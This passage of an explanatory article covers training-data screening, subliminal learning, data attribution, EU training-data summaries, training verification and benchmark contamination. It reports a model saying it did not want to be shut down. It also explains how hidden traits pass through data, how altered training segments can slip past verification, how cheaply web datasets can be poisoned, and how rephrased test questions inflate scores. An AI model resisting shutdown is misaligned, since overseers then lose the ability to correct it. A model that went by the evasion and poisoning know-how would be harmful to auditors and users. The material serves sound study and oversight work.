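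The comparison with the model's own answers matters because some prompts require an unpleasant answer. A villain's speech in a story has a high value along the malice vector, but training on it changes the model little if the model would have written much the same speech anyway.

The scores predicted fairly well how strongly models with seven and eight billion parameters showed each trait after training. In data from real conversations, examples with high scores strengthened a trait more than random ones did, even after a language model had removed those that openly displayed the trait. A human reviewer would likely approve the examples that remained.

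The main weakness of screening data with persona vectors is that a developer has to name the trait in advance. Vectors for malice and flattery would not have flagged the data that made a model act as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Screening also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write its own answer to every question in the dataset. The collection from Ye and colleagues would be a demanding test of the method, but their main experiments did not include it. The only automated predictors in those experiments were language models that read the data.

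### Putting a hidden effect into words

Some training data affects a model in ways that reading the data would not reveal. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data written by another model that has it, even though the data never mentions the trait. In the standard demonstration, a model told to love cats writes number sequences, and a second model trained on them also comes to prefer cats. A subset of ordinary data with no particular author can also carry a trait that readers do not see.

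*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method that describes such an effect in plain language without needing a list of traits. It searches for a system prompt that would make the unchanged model write such data, instead of training the model on the data.

The reasoning is as follows. If a model wrote the data under a prompt s\*, the average loss on that data under any other prompt s is

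loss(s) = loss(s\*) + D(s\*, s)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, familiar from Olmix, between the predictions under the two prompts. It is never negative, so the original prompt gives the lowest possible loss. Suppose that under s\* the next number is 7 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. The average loss under s\* is then 0.673. A prompt that makes the two numbers equally likely gives 0.693, and one that makes 7 too likely, at 0.8, gives 0.778.

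The differences are small, and nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE searches in three steps:

1. It replaces the words of the system prompt with lists of adjustable numbers and tunes them by gradient steps until the loss on the data is low. The result works as a prompt, but people can't read it.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. Because the model often gives a generic reply, it builds the description one sentence at a time. It tries 64 possible continuations in each round and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

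Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number sequences from models that had been told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The prompt it recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also asks the model to describe its prompt succeeded in 7 of 20. The other methods failed every time, and some of them found gibberish prompts that lowered the loss. The sentence-by-sentence search contributed little here, because choosing the best of many complete descriptions also succeeded 18 times, but it helped more in harder cases.

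Real training data mixes many sources, so Hu and colleagues replaced part of the data with unrelated numbers. As they replaced more, the effect on a trained model faded and SALVE named the animal less often. With few exceptions, SALVE could still name the animal as long as enough of the original data remained to change the trained model's behaviour.

SALVE also identified the animal in data that had no visible effect on the model trained on it. This was not a false alarm, because the preference did appear when Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the model. A dataset that seems safe when tested with one training method can therefore still have unwanted effects with another.

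The method was less reliable in two other settings. In the first, the researchers gave the original model its preference by altering its internal activity instead of prompting it. SALVE named the animal much less often. In about a third of these runs, it found a description with the right animal but selected another that fitted the data better. A change inside a model may have no exact equivalent in words, in which case a short description has to leave something out.

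The second setting used real examples of better and worse answers, taken from subsets that made models flattering or malicious when they were trained on them. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs produced a description from which a language model could usually guess the trait. Random subsets almost never produced a false alarm. But a developer would not know which run to trust. One recovered prompt for flattery included an instruction never to say anything negative about people, followed by unrelated text about carbohydrates. Another read only "It's me, a friend. I've got the best movie for you."

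### Tracing behaviour back to examples

Developers can use persona vectors and SALVE to examine data before training. If a model already misbehaves, they can trace the behavior to the training examples that caused it, which researchers call *data attribution*. They can do this with the influence functions described in the section on LESS, or with LESS's gradient score if the unwanted answer replaces the validation example.

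In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one response they studied, a model playing an AI assistant wrote that it did not want to be shut down. The training texts that most influenced this response mostly just shared words with it for a model of 810 million parameters, but were about survival and about AI with human feelings for the largest model. This is some evidence that large models generalise from the themes of their training text, as the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment assumes.

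The study also found that influence was usually spread over many texts, which makes side effects harder to trace. Suppose 10,000 examples each raise the rate of a bad behaviour by 0.002 percentage points, for a total of 20 points. Removing the 100 most influential examples would lower the rate by only about 0.2 points. A reviewer reading those 100 might also see nothing wrong, since a side effect by definition comes from examples that seem unrelated to it.

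Influence estimates are approximations, so a developer should check them by removing the suspect examples and training again. *Datamodels* (2022), by Ilyas, Park and colleagues, bases its estimates on this kind of retraining. They trained a very large number of image classifiers on random subsets of the same data, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set. Olmix does something similar with domains, but here the formula has one unknown for every example. The predictions were accurate for small classifiers, but so many training runs would take far too much compute for a large language model.

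Attribution is more practical for whole components of the training data. A developer with ten components can leave out each one in turn, which takes ten extra training runs. Those runs can use small models if the behaviour also appears in them. This would have shown that the business training caused dishonesty, if it did so on its own. If either of two components could cause the behaviour by itself, removing only one would change nothing, and the developer would also have to try leaving out pairs.

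## What regulators and auditors can check about training data

People outside a company cannot trace a model's behaviour to its source by retraining the model, because they do not have the training data and often know little about it. The European Union now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. This can help answer some copyright questions, but a developer could steer a model quite differently without changing the summary. Researchers have designed stronger checks but have tested them only on small models.

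### What the European Union asks for

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a *general-purpose AI model* (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that providers fill in. Providers must publish the summary by the day the model enters the market, but they have until August 2027 for models that entered before 2 August 2025. A company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added.

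These are the main entries for a text model:

| Kind of data | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| All text together | One of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion |
| Public datasets | The name of each one that makes up over 3% of the public data, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and of what type (text, images and so on) |
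| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the provider crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of domain names |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it |

The list of domain names must cover the top 10% by amount of content scraped. If a crawler took text from 20 million sites, the list would have 2 million entries. Small companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. The list does not have to state how much text came from each site, or from which pages. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rights holders' questions about sites that are not listed.

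The Commission deliberately left out mixture weights, and its notice states that the template does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources". The template also leaves out most filtering rules. Providers describe in general terms how they remove illegal content, but the template explicitly excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable from what they must disclose. They would not have to disclose a filter for weapons-related biology either, since most of what it removes is scientific text that is legal.

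The summary's purpose helps explain these gaps. The Commission mainly wants it to help people exercise their legal rights, especially copyright, although the Commission also mentions research into a model's limitations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can see more than the public. Annex XI of the AI Act requires most providers to keep technical documentation on how they obtained, selected and filtered their data, and the Office can request this documentation.

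### Three published summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 are typical of the summaries that large companies publish. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a model with openly available training data. The grades in the last row come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers in Dublin.

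| Entry | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face | Six text datasets, with links |
| Domain names crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com and .org | None listed |
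| Weight of each source | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Grade for transparency / usefulness | C+ / D+ | C / D+ | B+ / A+ |

Neither company gave the list of domain names that the template asks for. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review from August, found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most named Common Crawl without stating which of its many versions they had used.

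Such a list could matter in court. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's Court of Justice that nothing supported the assumption that Gemini had been trained on the publisher's articles. He therefore considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible.

OpenAI's summaries also show how little the form can reveal about changes between models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) covers a model that entered the market nine months before GPT-6 Astra, yet it matches the GPT-6 Astra summary almost word for word. Apart from names and dates, the main differences are that GPT-6 Astra trained on more video and on synthetic data from newer models. OpenAI also says that the crawl for GPT-6 Astra began in March 2013, before the company existed, and does not explain this. Maynard,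 who built a dataset of these summaries, argues that their value lies in comparison because the template by design limits what any single one can reveal, but these two give a reader little to compare.

### Enforcement in late 2026

More than six months after the template came out, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) found no summaries from any major provider. OpenAI's first summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, over seven months after the model's release and three days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December, when it judged that another 46 models still lacked one.

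The European Commission can now inspect AI models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

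The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers and that the copyright questions were aimed especially at companies without a summary. No fine over a summary appears to have become public by early December.

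Enforcement can make providers fill in the form, but it does less to show that their answers are true. The AI Office checks whether a summary is complete and correctly filled in, but the Commission's notice rules out checking whether particular works were used. The outside grades have a similar limit. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Methodology*, describe 242 questions for grading a summary and assume that its entries are correct unless they contradict each other. A detailed, consistent summary could therefore earn a top grade even if it was false.

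### Same sources, different weights

Even an accurate summary may not show how a developer steered a model. Suppose a developer has the four filtered sources below and trains two models on 10 trillion tokens each. Model A uses the natural mixture, while Model B gets much more code and mathematics.

| Source | Tokens available | Share in Model A | Share in Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 9.0 trillion | 74% | 45% |
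| Public code dataset | 1.0 trillion | 8% | 35% |
| Public mathematics dataset | 0.2 trillion | 2% | 8% |
| The developer's own crawl | 2.0 trillion | 16% | 12% |

In the *Olmix* experiments, smaller changes than this clearly affected what models could do. But both models draw on the same 12.2 trillion tokens, so the developer ticks "more than 10 trillion" for each. The web pages and the code each exceed 3% of the public data, so the developer names both datasets in both summaries. The mathematics dataset is 2% of the public data and needs only a general description, even though Model B is trained on it four times. The list of domain names also stays the same, because it depends on how much the crawler scraped.

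The two models' summaries would differ only in the model's name and release date. The Commission lets a provider use one summary for several models if the other entries are identical, so one document could cover both.

The answers on the form can also change even when the training stays almost the same. The developer could get Model B's mixture by deleting half of the Common Crawl pages before training, instead of sampling from them less often. The template counts data after filtering, so the total would fall to 7.7 trillion tokens, which is in the lower size range. The mathematics dataset would then make up 3.5% of the public data, so the developer would have to name it.

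Other kinds of steering are just as hard to see. OpenAI lists "safety" among the purposes of its synthetic data, and a summary might use only that word to describe a large collection of stories about well-behaved AI. The template has no specific field for a change such as Anthropic leaving the business training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

A provider can voluntarily disclose more. The Swiss institute states that the amount of text in each language follows that language's natural frequency on the web. It also discloses a form of token weighting that excludes about one token in 50 from the loss, to keep the model from memorising long passages. An earlier proposal by the advocacy group Open Future (2024) would have required a weighted list of the top domain names and the purpose of each dataset, such as instruction tuning. These disclosures would have shown at least some of the difference between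 a general model and one built for code.

### Proof of training data

An auditor who needs to distinguish Model A from Model B has to examine the training run itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to do this, which they call *proof of training data*. During training, the developer records:

1. the training data and the order in which the model reads it
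2. the training code and settings, including the random seed that determines the starting parameters and the shuffling of the data
3. checkpoints of the model at regular intervals

The developer also commits to this record with *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if the files do, so later edits can be detected. A verifier then picks some of the segments between checkpoints. For each one, they load the first checkpoint, repeat the training on the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The match is rarely exact, because graphics processors can round the same calculation slightly differently, so the verifier has to allow a small difference.

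Choi and colleagues add two defences against forged records. First, the developer must fix the random seed in advance, in a way the verifier can check, so that the developer cannot search for a seed that makes a false record fit. The second defence relies on the fact that a model briefly predicts a text better after training on it. The verifier measures how much the loss fell between two checkpoints, both on the texts listed for that segment of training and on similar texts held out of training. If the listed texts show no greater drop, the model probably did not train on them. This test takes far less compute than repeating the training.

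A successful check shows that the recorded data very probably produced these parameters. The verifier can then count the tokens from each source and calculate the mixture weights, which the EU summary omits. The verifier must also confirm that the last checkpoint is the model the company sells.

In experiments mainly on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the checks caught a wide range of attacks, including all the known attacks on earlier schemes. They are weaker against small additions of unrecorded data. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer secretly altered k of them. If the verifier repeats a random share s of the segments, the chance of catching at least one altered segment is about

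1 − (1 − s)^k

If a developer alters 10 segments of a training run, an auditor who repeats 2% of the training has an 18% chance of catching the developer, and one who repeats 20% has an 89% chance. If the developer alters a single segment, the chances fall to 2% and 20%. One segment could easily hold the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misbehave.

Verification also requires a lot of storage. To restart training from a checkpoint, the verifier needs the parameters and the running averages kept by the Adam optimiser, which together take about 12 bytes per parameter. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that is 384 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 384 terabytes for 1,000 checkpoints. The verifier also needs access to the data and the checkpoints, which companies guard closely.

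Later work has reduced some of these problems. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the developer trains at higher precision and logs certain rounding decisions. An auditor with a different type of graphics processor could then reproduce the training of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model exactly, so the auditor no longer had to tolerate small differences.

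*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) presents a way to prove mathematically that a model was trained correctly without revealing the data or the model. A verifier can check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a modern language model is thousands of times larger than that classifier.

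Even a complete and authentic record does not show what a model will learn from the data. Number sequences that transmit a preference for cats to a model trained on them would pass every one of these checks. The machine learning researchers who read datasets for a study by Ye and colleagues seldom predicted the side effect that the datasets were designed to produce. An auditor could still use the record for the leave-one-out tests described in the previous section.

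### Keeping tests out of the training data

Auditors also test the finished model, and a good score means little if the model has memorised leaked questions.

The usual protection is *decontamination*, which means removing text that shares long word sequences with a test question, but this misses reworded questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded test questions. The model scored about as well on MMLU as GPT-4, a far more capable model, and word matching did not detect the reworded questions.

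Test authors can help by marking their files. Every file in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes the same long random code, called a *canary string*, and a request that developers discard any document containing it. The code also allows a check after training, because a model that can complete it has almost certainly read a page containing it. But the marker doesn't keep the questions out of training data if someone copies them without the code or a developer doesn't filter for it. OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data and dropped the benchmark from its reported results.

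Keeping the questions private is safer. Anthropic had to correct its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 over ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual reasoning puzzles. The first version reported scores on the public test set and stated that the model had trained only on the public training set, but it had trained on a mixture of both. Anthropic replaced the scores with results on a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. The misstatement was apparently accidental, and an outsider could hardly have known about it.

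The EU summary would not expose a leak like this. A benchmark of 14,000 questions might contain a few million tokens, while the 3% threshold for naming a dataset would be 300 billion tokens in a public collection of 10 trillion.

A developer can make a test less informative without copying any of its questions. BETR raised scores on its target benchmarks without a matching gain elsewhere, and leaked questions explained little of the increase. The same could happen with a safety test if a developer adds documents about situations like those in the questions. The score would then be a worse guide to how the model behaves in other situations, even though no question had leaked.

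Using tests to choose training data is not necessarily dishonest, since developers need some way to measure progress. An auditor can ask which tests guided the choice and give their results less weight. Better still, the auditor can write new tests after the developer has finalized the training data. The EU template does not cover which tests a provider used to choose data.

### The case for secrecy

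Developers object to fuller disclosure partly for commercial reasons. Finding a good mixture can take hundreds of small training runs, and a competitor could copy the published result without doing that work. The Commission accepted much of this argument when it kept the details of data curation out of the template. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also gave broad descriptions in their first disclosures under a California law.

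Open Future's *Sufficiently detailed?* (2024) argues that trade secrets should not be a blanket justification for withholding information. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* similarly argues that the law gives trade secrets due consideration, not absolute deference. A data mixture may also be worth less to a competitor than its owner fears, as the Mellum2 developers found when they tried Olmo 3's mix of long documents. However, the organisations behind Olmo and Apertus set out to be open, so their example does not show what disclosure would cost a company that makes its money by selling access to its models.

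The other objection is that some details would help people do harm. A full list of the terms and documents that a biology filter removes would be a guide to dangerous material. A list of exact web addresses can also help an attacker. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) calculated that they could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large public datasets.

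These are good reasons to withhold blocklists and exact addresses, but much weaker reasons to withhold mixture weights, because knowing that 35% of a model's training data was code wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or tamper with the data. A developer could also publish the share of documents a filter removed, and their broad subjects, without releasing the list of terms.

Naming websites also exposes a company to lawsuits. The AI Accountability Lab points out that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and that Anthropic's summary names no scraped sites. Yet one purpose of the EU summary is to help rights holders make such claims.

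Giving the details to a regulator or an independent verifier instead of the public would remove much of the conflict. A verifier could work on the developer's computers and report only agreed facts, such as the share of code in the training data or the absence of a particular dataset. The AI Office already has the legal power to demand documents and access to models, but it would need enough technical staff to use that power in this way for dozens of providers.
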